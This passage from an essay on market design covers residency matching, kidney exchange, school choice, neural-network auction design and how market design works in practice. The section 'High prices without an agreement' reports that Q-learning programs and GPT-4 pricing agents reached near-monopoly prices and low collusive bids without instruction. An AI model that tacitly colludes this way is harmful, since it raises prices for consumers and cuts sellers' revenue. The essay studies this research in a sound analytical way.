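| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

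Changing which side proposed affected only about 0.1 percent of applicants and about 0.5 percent of training programmes. The last two columns are upper limits, and even the few people counted there could not have known they were in that group.

If students had been ranking hospitals strategically under the old system, their lists would not show what they wanted, and these figures would mean little. Roth and Peranson checked this with simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When each of 1,000 applicants could interview everywhere, more than 90 percent got different jobs in different stable matchings. With 15 interviews each and more than 10,000 posts, the share fell below 0.1 percent. Real applicants interview at only a few hospitals, so the small effect is what the theory predicts for a market of this size.

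The NRMP adopted the new procedure in 1997 and first used it in March 1998. Students had lobbied for it, and hospitals had little reason to resist because they stood to lose so little. For most applicants the benefit was advice they could trust rather than a better job, since the organisers could now tell them to rank hospitals in their true order. The procedure still offers no guarantee for couples. Klaus, Klijn and Massó (2005) showed in *Some Things Couples always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings* that it can miss a stable matching even when one exists. In practice, though, couples do well. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted rankings for 44,344 posts, and 93.0 percent of the 1,258 couples matched (NRMP, *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers*, 2026).

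Hospitals set salaries before the match begins, so they cannot raise an offer to attract a particular doctor. In 2002 lawyers for three former residents sued, arguing that this held down pay. Bulow and Levin, two of SpectrumCo's advisers in 2006, published a model that gave the argument some support. Muriel Niederle and Roth found no difference in pay between medical subspecialties that used a match and those that did not, though Roth was defending a system he had helped to design. The court did not have to settle the question. As Roth recounts in *Al Roth's Game Theory, Experimental Economics, and Market Design Page*, Congress declared in 2004 that the match did not break antitrust law, and a judge dismissed the case that August.

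### Kidney exchange

A healthy person can live with one kidney, and many patients have a relative or friend willing to give them one, but often the donor's blood group or tissue doesn't suit the patient. The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 bans giving or receiving an organ for "valuable consideration", so the patient can't sell the unsuitable kidney and buy another. But two patients in this position can swap donors.

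Larger exchanges can help more people. Suppose three patients have blood groups O, A and B, and their donors have groups A, B and O respectively. Among these groups, an O kidney suits any patient, while an A or B kidney suits only a patient of the same group. The third patient has a donor with a compatible blood group but cannot take the kidney because of antibodies against that donor's tissue. The second and third pairs could swap kidneys, but the first patient would then go without. In a three-way exchange, the third donor gives to the first patient, the first donor to the second patient and the second donor to the third, so all three get a kidney. *Efficient Kidney Exchange* shows that adding three-way exchanges to two-way ones substantially increases the number of possible transplants, while exchanges of more than three pairs add less.

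The need to operate on everyone at once limits the length of these cycles. Nobody can be forced to give up a kidney, so a donor could back out after their own patient had received one, leaving another patient without a kidney even though that patient's donor had already given one. Hospitals therefore usually do all the operations in a cycle at the same time, which takes four operating rooms for two pairs and six for three. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* describes the country's first three-way exchange, in August 2024, which used six operating rooms at once.

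A chain avoids the problem. It starts with someone who gives a kidney to a stranger without asking for anything in return. That patient's own incompatible donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. If a donor backs out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has a donor to offer in another exchange. The operations can therefore take place weeks apart, and the chain can be long. Chains also help patients who are hard to match, because the last donor doesn't have to be compatible with the first patient.

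Surgeons carried out the first kidney exchanges without help from economists, but there were very few. By the end of 2004 the fourteen transplant centres in New England had managed five two-way swaps. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, in *Kidney Exchange* (2004), worked out how to organise exchanges on a larger scale, and then helped surgeons in Boston to found a regional programme. Their first method allowed cycles of any length, but the surgeons' limits made it impractical, so they designed new rules for swaps between two pairs.

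Lawyers also had to decide whether a swap counted as payment. In 2007 the Justice Department concluded that it did not, and Congress wrote this into law that December. The law uses the term "paired donation" rather than "exchange".

The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) counts 6,419 kidney transplants from living donors in the United States in 2024, of which 23.4 percent, or about 1,500, came through exchanges. Exchange increased the total number of transplants by less than that, because some of these patients would eventually have received a kidney from a dead donor. Even they probably gained, since kidneys from living donors tend to last longer, and each of them left a place in the queue for someone else. Most of this gain did not come at another party's expense, unlike a bidder's savings on a lease.

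In Britain, kidney exchanges led to 97 transplants in the year to March 2024, from 17 two-way and 21 three-way cycles (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Activity*). The software proposes matches, which doctors then have to test. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*, 72 percent of the transplants the scheme identifies go ahead.

Kidney exchange doesn't help patients who have no willing donor. At the end of 2024, 30.5 percent of the American adults waiting for a kidney were Black, but Black patients received only 13.0 percent of that year's adult transplants from living donors. More than 90,000 Americans are still waiting for a kidney, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Some economists argue that paying donors would shorten the waiting list. Opponents object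 that most of the sellers would be poor, a disagreement that can't be resolved with matching theory.

### School choice

From 1999 to 2005 Boston assigned children to public schools using what economists now call the Boston mechanism. Families ranked the schools. Each school first considered the children who had ranked it first and admitted those with the highest priority, such as children who had a sibling there or lived nearby. These admissions were final, so children who had ranked the school second could get only the places that were left.

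Suppose Kim, Lee and Max all prefer North School, then Park, then Hill, and each school has one place. Kim has priority at North, and Lee has priority over Max at Park. If all three rank the schools truthfully, Kim gets North, Lee gets Park and Max gets Hill. But suppose Max's parents realise he has no chance at North and put Park first. Park admits him in the first round. Lee, who ranked the schools truthfully, loses North to Kim, finds Park full and goes to Hill.

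Max's place at Park is an example of strategic leverage, and his gain is entirely Lee's loss. A parents' group in Boston actually met to share this kind of advice. Its members knew it was a mistake to list popular schools as their first two choices, but many other families did not know this. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Roth and Tayfun Sönmez examined one year's applications and found that about a fifth of the children had listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices. Roughly a quarter of those children got no place at any school they had listed.

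In 2005 Boston switched to deferred acceptance, with the children applying. Max now gains nothing by putting Park first. Park holds his application, but when North rejects Lee, she applies to Park, which drops Max because Lee has priority. Boston's school superintendent argued that the change would protect parents who did not strategise or did so badly. Similar concerns led England in 2007 to ban admission rules that gave preference to families who had ranked a school first.

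Families who had mastered the old rules lost out from the change. Pathak and Sönmez proved in 2008 that such families do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, if play settles on the equilibrium they like best. A more public-spirited argument for the old rules is that they let a family that badly wants one school take a risk to get it, while deferred acceptance ignores how strongly anyone feels. But that argument depends on families understanding the risk, and in Boston many apparently did not.

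New York adopted deferred acceptance for its high schools a little earlier, for students entering in 2004. Under the previous system, about 30,000 students a year had ended up at schools they had not listed. In the first year of the new system, about 3,000 did. The city had also started letting students list twelve programmes instead of five, so the new procedure doesn't explain the whole drop. Students who liked more than twelve programmes still had to think about which ones to leave out.

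### Misreporting when the truth is best

Some people try to manipulate these systems even when they can't gain by it. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 American medical students a matching task, with money at stake, just after they had taken part in the real match. Truthful ranking was the best strategy, yet 23 percent misreported their preferences.

Misreporting is harder to detect in a real match, because researchers rarely know what applicants want. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found an exception in the Israeli match for graduate places in psychology. Applicants could rank the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. The scholarship came with no conditions, so anyone who wanted the place should have preferred it with the money. Nearly a fifth of the applicants who ranked such programmes put the unfunded place higher or left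 out the funded one. They may have believed that asking for less would improve their chances of admission.

Some misreports do no harm, such as leaving out a hospital that would never have accepted the student. But applicants have to trust that reporting truthfully is safe. Bidders in a rising-price auction can see for themselves when to stop, whereas applicants can't watch deferred acceptance run, and few have read the proof that truthful reporting is their best strategy. In Israel, weaker applicants made the mistake more often. If the same is true elsewhere, strategy-proof rules prevent applicants from gaining through clever play, but those who misunderstand the rules can still lose out, and weaker applicants are the most likely to do so.

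## AI systems as bidders and auction designers

Myerson's theory of the revenue-maximising auction covers the sale of one object. With two objects the problem is much harder, even if there is only one buyer. Suppose the buyer's values for the two are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson's formula gives a price of ½ for each, which earns 0.5 on average. Selling them only as a pair, for about 0.82, earns 0.544. The best plan is to charge 2/3 for either one or about 0.86 for both, which earns 0.549. Economists did not publish that answer until 2006, and a decade later they still had no general solution for two bidders and two objects.

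### Neural networks that search for auctions

In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called RegretNet to design auctions, using 640,000 randomly drawn sets of bidders' values. The network takes bids as input and outputs each bidder's payment and probability of winning each item. At each training step, they searched for the most profitable lie each bidder could tell, then adjusted the network to raise revenue and reduce the gain from lying. If no bidder could ever gain by lying, the auction would be strategy-proof.

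In the two-object sale above, the network's auction earned 0.554, slightly more than the true optimum. This is possible only because the buyer could still gain a little by lying (less than 0.001 on average). The network's rule was also close to the optimal one, both in this sale and in four other one-buyer sales that theorists had already solved. For two bidders and two items, which theorists had not solved, its auction earned 0.878, about 2 percent more than the best auctions from earlier computer searches. The network could also handle five bidders and ten items.

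RegretNet's new auctions had no proof that they were optimal. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) trains a network to calculate an upper bound on the revenue any auction could earn, which shows a designer how far a particular auction might fall short.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) drops another of Myerson's assumptions, that bidders' values are independent. In a strategy-proof auction of one object, a winner who raises their bid must still win. Myerson's rule gives the object to the bidder who adds most to expected revenue. But when values are correlated, one bidder's higher bid also changes the seller's estimate of what the others would pay, so a bidder can lose by bidding more. Computer scientists have proved that even approximating the best rule that avoids this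 fault is intractable in general.

Guo and his co-authors trained a network to imitate the faulty rule, but made it so small that it could not copy the rule's irregularities and often smoothed them away. A separate program then ran an exact check for remaining faults, and a repair step removed them by raising the winner's price. In the main comparison, revenue was on average within 0.26 percent of an upper limit that no strategy-proof auction may be able to reach. The best alternative was 2.7 percent below that limit. The tests covered 65 distributions of values, some of them based on consumer, financial and industrial data.

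Both systems needed the distribution of bidders' values as an input. Neither modeled how people behave, because a strategy-proof auction is supposed to make that unnecessary. In practice, obtaining the distribution is the hard part, as it was for Yahoo.

Bidders would also have to trust a rule they can't read, which the owner of a single station in the incentive auction didn't have to do. Researchers have mostly judged these networks by their outputs, though *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) examines what their internal features represent.

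An auction can also collect information about values as it runs. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, trained a separate network on each bidder's answers. Early rounds ask which bundle a bidder would buy at given prices, and later rounds ask what a particular bundle is worth. Questions about prices are easier to answer, but they show only that a bundle is worth at least its price. The paper proves that in some auctions no number of price questions can secure much more than half of the possible value. In simulations, combining the two kinds of question reduced the value lost to poor allocations by up to a factor of ten compared with the best earlier design, and needed up to 58 percent fewer questions. The simulated bidders always answered truthfully, but the later questions are not strategy-proof.

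### Learning to bid in clock auctions

Spectrum auctions run for many rounds and are rarely strategy-proof, so a designer who changes a rule has to predict how bidders will respond. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) studies those responses by having learning programs bid against each other.

They studied how the auctioneer in a clock auction decides whose request to process first when two bidders ask to give up licences at once. The order matters because the auctioneer rejects a request if it would take demand below supply. Canada has put the bidders in random order and processed each bidder's whole request in turn. The alternative is to shuffle the requests licence by licence.

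The test auction has one full licence and four partial ones, each with 60 percent of its bandwidth. Two bidders have each been bidding for three partial licences. These are now expensive, and each bidder would like to swap two of them for the full one. If both try, only two of their four requests to drop a partial licence can go through. Under the Canadian rule, one bidder makes the swap and the other keeps all three. Under the alternative, there is a two-in-three chance that each bidder gives up one partial licence, which doesn't free enough eligibility for either to bid for the full licence.

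d'Eon and colleagues first simulated straightforward bidders, who always ask for whatever would be most profitable at current prices. With these bidders the Canadian rule raised more revenue, because the alternative often left a licence unsold. Then they ran 1,000 training sessions with two learning algorithms, and 904 reached an exact equilibrium. The learned strategies avoided simultaneous swaps under the alternative rule. When bidders were sufficiently unsure of each other's values, this could make the auction longer and raise more revenue than the Canadian rule, which is the opposite of the first result.

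The Canadian rule came out ahead again with a third bidder and a fifth partial licence, but the researchers could check how close play was to equilibrium in only 46 of 100 sessions with the better algorithm. This evidence isn't enough for a regulator to choose a rule, but it is a reason not to rely on simulations with straightforward bidders.

The researchers gave the programs the rules and a set of values drawn from a model based partly on a 2014 Canadian auction. The programs had no model of human bidders and learned only by playing each other. During training, the researchers made opponents move at random 1 percent of the time to discourage strategies that work only if everyone coordinates perfectly.

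*Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) models the clock auction that France used for 5G spectrum in 2020 from a bidder's point of view. Some of the researchers work for the phone company Orange. Suppose two blocks are worth 10 and 8 to a bidder, a rival wants one of them, and the price is now 4. A straightforward bidder keeps asking for both. If the rival gives up at 5, the bidder's profit is 5 + 3 = 8, but if the rival lasts until 7, it is only 3 + 1 = 4. Settling for one block now would end the auction with a profit of 6. So the best choice depends on how long the rival is likely to last.

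Calculating backwards from the last possible round gives the best strategy against straightforward rivals. In simulations with France's 11 blocks, this strategy earned about 94 percent of what a perfectly informed bidder would have made. Straightforward bidding earned about 88 percent in the same kind of test, so most of the profit didn't require the new strategy.

This method uses a very simple model of behaviour and needs the distribution of rivals' values. In the simulations, that distribution was correct by construction. According to the paper, a real company would find it hard to obtain because phone companies keep their valuations secret.

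### Canada's 3800 MHz auction

Real auctions are far larger than these models. The largest model that d'Eon and colleagues tried had three bidders and six licences. Canada's 2023 sale of the 3800 MHz band lasted 98 rounds, awarded 4,099 licences to 20 bidders and raised C$2.16 billion. Nobody can calculate an equilibrium for a game of that size, and it would probably have many equilibria.

Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, assumed that the bidders were straightforward and that each company considered only the bundles it had actually bid on. They smoothed the records to remove bids that moved in and out of a licence, calculated the lowest values consistent with the remaining bids, and used those values to simulate the auction. The simulation gave licences to much the same companies as the real sale, but its revenue was 6 to 10 percent lower.

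That is a good fit, but the values came from the same auction the simulation was meant to reproduce. Predicting what would happen under different rules is harder. The researchers simulated a version in which companies could promise to build more of their network in return for cheaper licences. For five major operators, the number of licences with the strongest commitment rose by about 20 percent, which would bring coverage to 3.3 million more Canadians.

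The smoothing may have removed the strategic bidding that a new rule would change. An earlier study by Fernando Beltrán found that bidders in Canadian auctions often departed from straightforward bidding. In d'Eon's much smaller example, the same assumption of straightforward bidding led to the wrong conclusion about which rule earns more. The Canadian model relies heavily on domain data, but 98 rounds of bids aren't enough to determine how the companies would bid under a different rule.

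d'Eon and colleagues did not expect companies to let a program bid in a spectrum auction without human oversight. They suggested using learned strategies to help human bidders prepare. In advertising, where software already sets many of the bids, a bad decision costs a few cents and the program can try again almost at once.

### High prices without an agreement

If every bidder uses the French strategy, they all ask for fewer blocks, the auction ends sooner, and each can expect to do at least as well as it would against straightforward rivals. The seller loses, even though the bidders have not communicated. In the 1999 German auction, by contrast, Mannesmann and T-Mobil needed a signal to divide the spectrum.

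Pricing programs can learn something similar by trial and error. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment in which two simulated firms repeatedly set prices. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running score for every action in every situation and comes to favour the highest-scoring one. The programs' only inputs were past prices and their own profits. In most versions, they ended up with 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that firms would make by acting as a monopoly instead of competing. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Human cartels punish cheating in the same way, but the researchers had not programmed this response.

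Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, in a market where demand and costs never changed. The result also depends on the learning method. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their scores for prices they had not charged, which requires a firm to have some knowledge of demand.

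The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that, in places with two stations, profit margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted pricing software and did not change when only one did. One would expect this if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers had no records of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. They also couldn't see what the software was doing.

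In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other and found that they settled on low bids, as colluding bidders would, in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. In a first-price auction, a program wins most cheaply by bidding just above its rival, which makes it easy for both to return to low bids after one of them experiments. Telling the programs afterwards what they would have needed to bid to win made the auction more competitive. Google had introduced this kind of feedback when its ad exchange moved to first-price auctions.

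Language models need far less practice. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market, and the agents soon charged well above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The finding carried over to auctions. The agents' only market data was the history of play, but they had learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about price wars and how to avoid them. It is an open question whether they would behave the same way against people or a mixture of different models.

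### Language models in sealed and clock auctions

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a formal explanation of why people bid better in a rising-clock auction than in a sealed second-price one. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if each participant has a strategy such that, at any point where they could depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

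Suppose a bidder values an item at $30. In a clock auction at $20, leaving earns nothing, and staying in with a plan to leave at $30 can't lose money. Once the price passes $30, staying in can lose money but can't make any, so the plan passes the test. In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding $30 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $35 is to win at a price close to zero and gain almost $30. Truthful bidding therefore fails the test, even though $35 never does better than $30 against the same rival bids. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see that.

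Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tried both formats on language models. Three bidders took part in each auction, with values drawn at random from $0 to $49. The researchers deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value:

| Model | Sealed second-price | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
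| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helped every model, as it had helped people in Li's experiments. But in the sealed auction the models made a different mistake, bidding below their value, whereas people tend to bid above it. The reasons for the improvement may differ too. In an experiment with people, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that bidding improved when participants could see the clock and when they heard that rivals had dropped out. The models did better without any information about rivals.

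The models' most common written plan for the sealed auction was to bid a little below value, as if it were a first-price auction. GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 percent of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Briefly explaining to the models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their rivals increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Neither effect is statistically significant in the most cautious test, which treats each of the four model families as a single observation. In a school-matching task, the models ranked 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only sends their application to the next school on the list reduced that share to 0.2 percent.

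These models could use only the rules, their own value and whatever they had learned about auctions in training. Newer models seem to have learned the theory as well. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within 3 cents of their value on average, and often wrote out the proof that truthful bidding is best.

The researchers then reworded their description of the same second-price auction, saying that the other bids set a "price to win". The two GPT-5 models kept bidding truthfully, but Gemini's average error rose to $2.24 and Claude Sonnet 5's to $8.70. In many of its plans, Claude correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, although it was bidding in a second-price one.

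## What made the theory usable: the cases compared

The sums in this table are not comparable with one another, because some are gains over an alternative and others are only totals.

| Case | Who gained, and how much | What theory supplied | Data | Who translated it | How they tested it | Who had authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil leases, from 1967 | Atlantic (later Arco): $300 million in one sale, as its engineer recalled | A model of bidding below one's estimate | Past lease sales | Company engineers | 20,000 simulated rounds | Atlantic, over its own bids |
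| US spectrum, 1994–96 | US government: $20 billion in revenue, gain from the design unknown | Reasons for open, simultaneous bidding; the activity rule | Very little, since bidders kept their values secret | Academic economists and FCC staff | Laboratory and mock auctions | FCC |
| Medical match, 1998 | Applicants: 0.1 percent got a different result, the rest got simpler advice | Stability and deferred acceptance | Rankings from past years | An economist and a specialist in running matches | Reruns of five past matches | NRMP board |
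| UK 3G licences, 2000 | UK government: £22.5 billion in revenue, gain from the design unknown | Warnings about entry and collusion | Number and strength of likely bidders | Academic economists | Comparison with later sales abroad | UK government |
| Kidney exchange, from 2004 | Patients: about 1,500 US transplants in 2024 | Rules for finding swaps | Blood groups and antibodies | Economists and surgeons | Medical tests of each proposed match | Hospitals, within the law |
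| Boston schools, 2005 | Families who ranked schools truthfully: amount unknown | A strategy-proof procedure | Past applications | Academic economists | Study of one year's applications | The school system |
| SpectrumCo, 2006 | SpectrumCo: $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion | Which prices to push up first | Public bids and rivals' budgets | Three economists | Budget forecast compared with ten FCC auctions | SpectrumCo, over its own bids |
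| Yahoo search ads, 2008 | Yahoo: 2.7 percent more revenue | Reserve-price formula and a model of bids | Several weeks of bids | Economists at Yahoo and Stanford | Random assignment of 461,648 keywords | Yahoo |
| Incentive auction, 2016–17 | Buyers, sellers and the Treasury: about $7 billion, before viewers' losses | Property rights and a simple descending auction | 2.7 million forbidden channel combinations | Economists, computer scientists and FCC engineers | National simulations | FCC, under a new law |
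| A publisher's display ads, 2017 | The publisher: 32 percent more revenue | Reserve-price formula | Exchange auction records | Two marketing researchers | Random assignment within 12 pairs | The publisher |

### How good the evidence is

Yahoo's experiment is the best evidence in the table that theory helped, although it shows the smallest gain in revenue. The largest sums are the weakest evidence. Yahoo chose at random which keywords kept the old reserve price, so a slump in advertising would have affected both groups. The publisher used the same method on only 12 pairs of spaces, so its 32 percent gain is much less certain. Both experiments compared the formula with a very low reserve price or none, so a sensible guess at the reserve price might have produced part of the gain.

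Comparisons that hold people's preferences fixed and change only the rules are nearly as good. The designers of the medical match ran the old and new procedures on the same rankings, and Kagel and Roth ran two matching procedures in one laboratory. The simulations of the incentive auction provide weaker evidence because the researchers had to estimate what each station was worth.

Real markets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Share prices fell between the British and Swiss 3G auctions, and New York let students list more schools the same year it changed its assignment procedure. A prediction made beforehand helps, as with Klemperer's warning about the Dutch 3G sale.

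An adviser's account of a single auction ranks lower still as evidence. Anyone can compare SpectrumCo's prices with its rivals', but there is no way to check what SpectrumCo would have paid without its advisers. No such public comparison exists for the $300 million from the oil leases.

Revenue totals come last because they mostly reflect demand, and sometimes the buyers' mistakes. Roth followed one paging licence that sold for $80 million in the FCC's first auction. The buyer resold it for $20 million in 1999, and in 2001 it sold for $3.6 million in a bankruptcy sale. The paging business also declined, so the fall in price doesn't prove that the first buyer overvalued the licence, but the full $80 million is still included in the famous $20 billion revenue total.

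Kidney exchange is hard to place in this ranking. The transplants are clearly valuable and easy to count, but the count doesn't separate the economists' contribution from those of the surgeons, the donor chains and the change in the law.

Most of the people who measured these gains had also helped produce them. After the incentive auction, the economist Glen Weyl pointed to academic and business ties between its designers and the economists who had helped private equity firms profit from it. Milgrom (2020), in *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, called this a "conspiratorial narrative". ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020) describes the dispute. The ties are a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't show that the design was bad.

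### Templates or stable tendencies

No real auction satisfies all the assumptions of an auction model, so why do the models help at all? One explanation, from John Stuart Mill and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, is that models can describe stable tendencies, which Cartwright calls capacities. For example, a negative charge repels another negative charge even when something else holds the second one in place. On this view, open bidding has a tendency to reduce the winner's curse, and a designer can combine it with other known tendencies much as an engineer adds up forces.

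Alexandrova and Northcott reject this for the 1994 auctions because Plott's experiments showed that the effect of one rule depended on the others. Plott would not even assume that open bidding would reduce the winner's curse when licences were worth more together. They propose that a model is an open formula, a template for a causal claim with the conditions left blank: "in situation x, feature F causes behaviour B". Using one takes three stages:

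1. Take a feature and a behaviour from the model. For example, a first-price rule causes people to bid less than their value.
2. Fill in the conditions to get a claim that could be true or false. They need not be the model's own assumptions. A designer can't check the exact distribution of bidders' values, but can specify inexperienced bidders, a certain program and a certain set of other rules.
3. Find or build a setting in which the feature really does cause the behaviour.

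The third stage takes most of the work, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will succeed. Alexandrova (2008), in *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*, adds that an experiment that met every assumption of a model would be pointless, because the result already follows logically from those assumptions. Experimenters learn something only when they relax the assumptions and test whether the effect still occurs.

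The success of 1994 therefore confirmed a particular package of rules and software, not auction theory. Alexandrova and Northcott note that New Zealand had much the same theory available when it sold a television licence for nothing. They compare the designers to Formula One teams, which all know the same physics but differ in how much they can spend on testing.

This fits the spectrum auctions well, but the history of matching is a problem for it. Roth lists 16 clearinghouses, mostly for young professionals. All nine that produced stable matchings were still running when he wrote in 2002, though lawyers in British Columbia had left theirs, and five of the seven unstable ones had failed. Edinburgh's doctors and America's osteopaths each abandoned an unstable procedure and then kept a stable one. The laboratory results agree, and an effect found among doctors, pharmacists and paid volunteers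 looks very much like a stable tendency.

Alexandrova and Northcott could answer that designers still have to confirm the claim in every new market, and that the two small unstable schemes that survived show why. That's fair, but after so many confirmations a designer has good reason to expect the same result in the next market. Yahoo's experiment also fits their view poorly, because the model supplied a price for each keyword as well as a template, and it correctly predicted larger gains where there were few advertisers. The open-formula view seems right for auctions with 130 pages of interacting rules but too pessimistic about simpler mechanisms.

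### Design as engineering

Roth compares market design to building suspension bridges. The basic physics deals with gravity and perfectly rigid beams, but a builder also has to account for metal, soil, wind and water, often by testing models because nobody can solve the equations. He argues that market designers likewise need computation and experiments as well as game theory.

Roth's best example is how his own approach to couples in the medical match changed. In 1984, as an academic, he could stop at proving that a stable matching might not exist. In 1995 the NRMP wanted a procedure that would work anyway, and wanted it quickly, so he relied on computer trials instead of a theorem. The medical match, the first FCC auctions and California's electricity market each took about a year to design. In *How Market Design Emerged from Game Theory*, a joint interview with Wilson, Roth (2019) recalls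 that when the two learned game theory, people treated a model as something they could examine "in its entirety". A designer also has to worry about whatever the model leaves out.

Practical work can also lead to new theory. When experimenters allowed package bids, the auctions took many more rounds. Partly for this reason, Ausubel and Milgrom analysed a simple package auction. They found that it works like deferred acceptance if bidders always make their most profitable offer at current prices. The seller provisionally holds the best set of offers and rejects the rest, as a hospital does with applications.

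Roth is more optimistic than Alexandrova and Northcott that practical knowledge carries over to new markets. Dentists, pharmacists, clinical psychologists and Canadian law firms adopted his procedure within a few years. But the Dutch copied the British 3G rules within months and lost most of the revenue they had expected.

The Dutch and Hong Kong sales are the hardest cases for the engineering view. More computing or laboratory work would not obviously have saved either. In the Dutch sale, one company frightened off a rival with a lawyer's letter, and in Hong Kong, companies lobbied the government to change a rule. Bridge builders don't have to plan for this kind of behavior from their materials. Roth accepts that politics is part of design, but his comparison with engineering offers little help with it.

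### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

Wilson's work suggests one reason why some designs work in more settings than others. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2021) wrote that a design "must be robust against variations" and cannot rely on the common knowledge that game theorists assume. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Real bidders do not start with such shared beliefs about each other's values. But in the simple first-price auction, bidding half your value is an equilibrium only if each bidder believes that the other's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, believes that the other believes the same, and expects the other to bid half their value too.

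Wilson had made this criticism in a 1987 survey, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, where he also asked whether familiar trading rules work well across a wide range of conditions. Economists now call the principle the Wilson doctrine. Markets have used much the same rules for centuries, and they contain no probability distributions. Wilson hoped to prove why these rules work, but his proof needed conditions he called "disappointingly strong".

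Deferred acceptance is the best case for the doctrine, at least on the applicants' side. Applicants can know that a truthful ranking is safe without forming any opinion about the other applicants. The owner of a single television station had the same advantage in the basic version of the incentive auction, but the added option of moving to another band complicated the choice.

A seller's beliefs can affect revenue through the reserve price, even when bidders don't need beliefs about each other to bid well. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, but the seller thinks they go up to 1 and sets a reserve of 0.5. Average revenue is then 0.154, compared with 0.25 at the correct reserve of 0.3 and 0.2 for a seller who ignores the theory and sets no reserve. Truthful bidding is best for the bidders in all three cases. Yahoo at least had bids from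 which to estimate the distribution of values.

The VCG mechanism is the most awkward case for Wilson's doctrine. Its participants need no beliefs about one another, yet hardly anyone uses it for large sales. The simultaneous ascending auction and the generalized second-price auction have been used for decades, though neither is strategy-proof. Both let bidders watch prices and adjust, so bidders can learn during the sale what the models assume they know beforehand. A well-advised bidder can learn faster than the others, as SpectrumCo did, and so may well prefer these auctions, even though a government has reason to want the kind of mechanism Wilson favored.

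### Making markets fit the theory

Some sociologists argue that the theory succeeded because economists changed the markets until they fitted it. They call this performativity, a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied sentences such as "I promise" that perform an act rather than describe one. According to the philosopher Uskali Mäki, Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie hold that economics likewise changes the world rather than describing it.

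Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Economics as Social Engineering?*, separate a strong version of the claim from a weak one. In the strong version, economists build institutions that turn people into the calculating individuals of the textbook. Callon's example is a strawberry auction set up in 1981 in the French village of Fontaines-en-Sologne, where impersonal bidding over batches laid out side by side replaced personal dealings. The weak version is only that economics helps to create markets and helps people calculate, which is true of almost any new market.

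MacKenzie distinguishes uses of economics that have no effect from uses that change a market, which may become more like the theory or less like it. His main example of a market becoming more like the theory involves a formula for pricing financial options. Traders adopted the formula, and for a time it described prices well. He thinks such cases may be rare.

Of the cases in the table, the incentive auction best supports the sociologists' argument, because Congress and the FCC changed the market to suit the mechanism. Congress redefined what a television station owned, and the FCC reduced the physics of interference to a list of forbidden combinations.

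The 1994 auctions are a poorer example, though sociologists have discussed them much more. Santos and Rodrigues ask which theory the auctions could have made true, since no model covered the whole sale. Nik-Khah adds that the companies' interests shaped the rules. Open bidding also let companies threaten one another, which made the market less like the competitive model.

The American medical students who misreported their preferences in the matching experiment are even harder to explain. An institution can reward the behaviour a model describes without getting people to behave that way. Callon describes the effort as "90 percent engineering and 10 percent theory", so his view is closer to Roth's than his stronger statements suggest.

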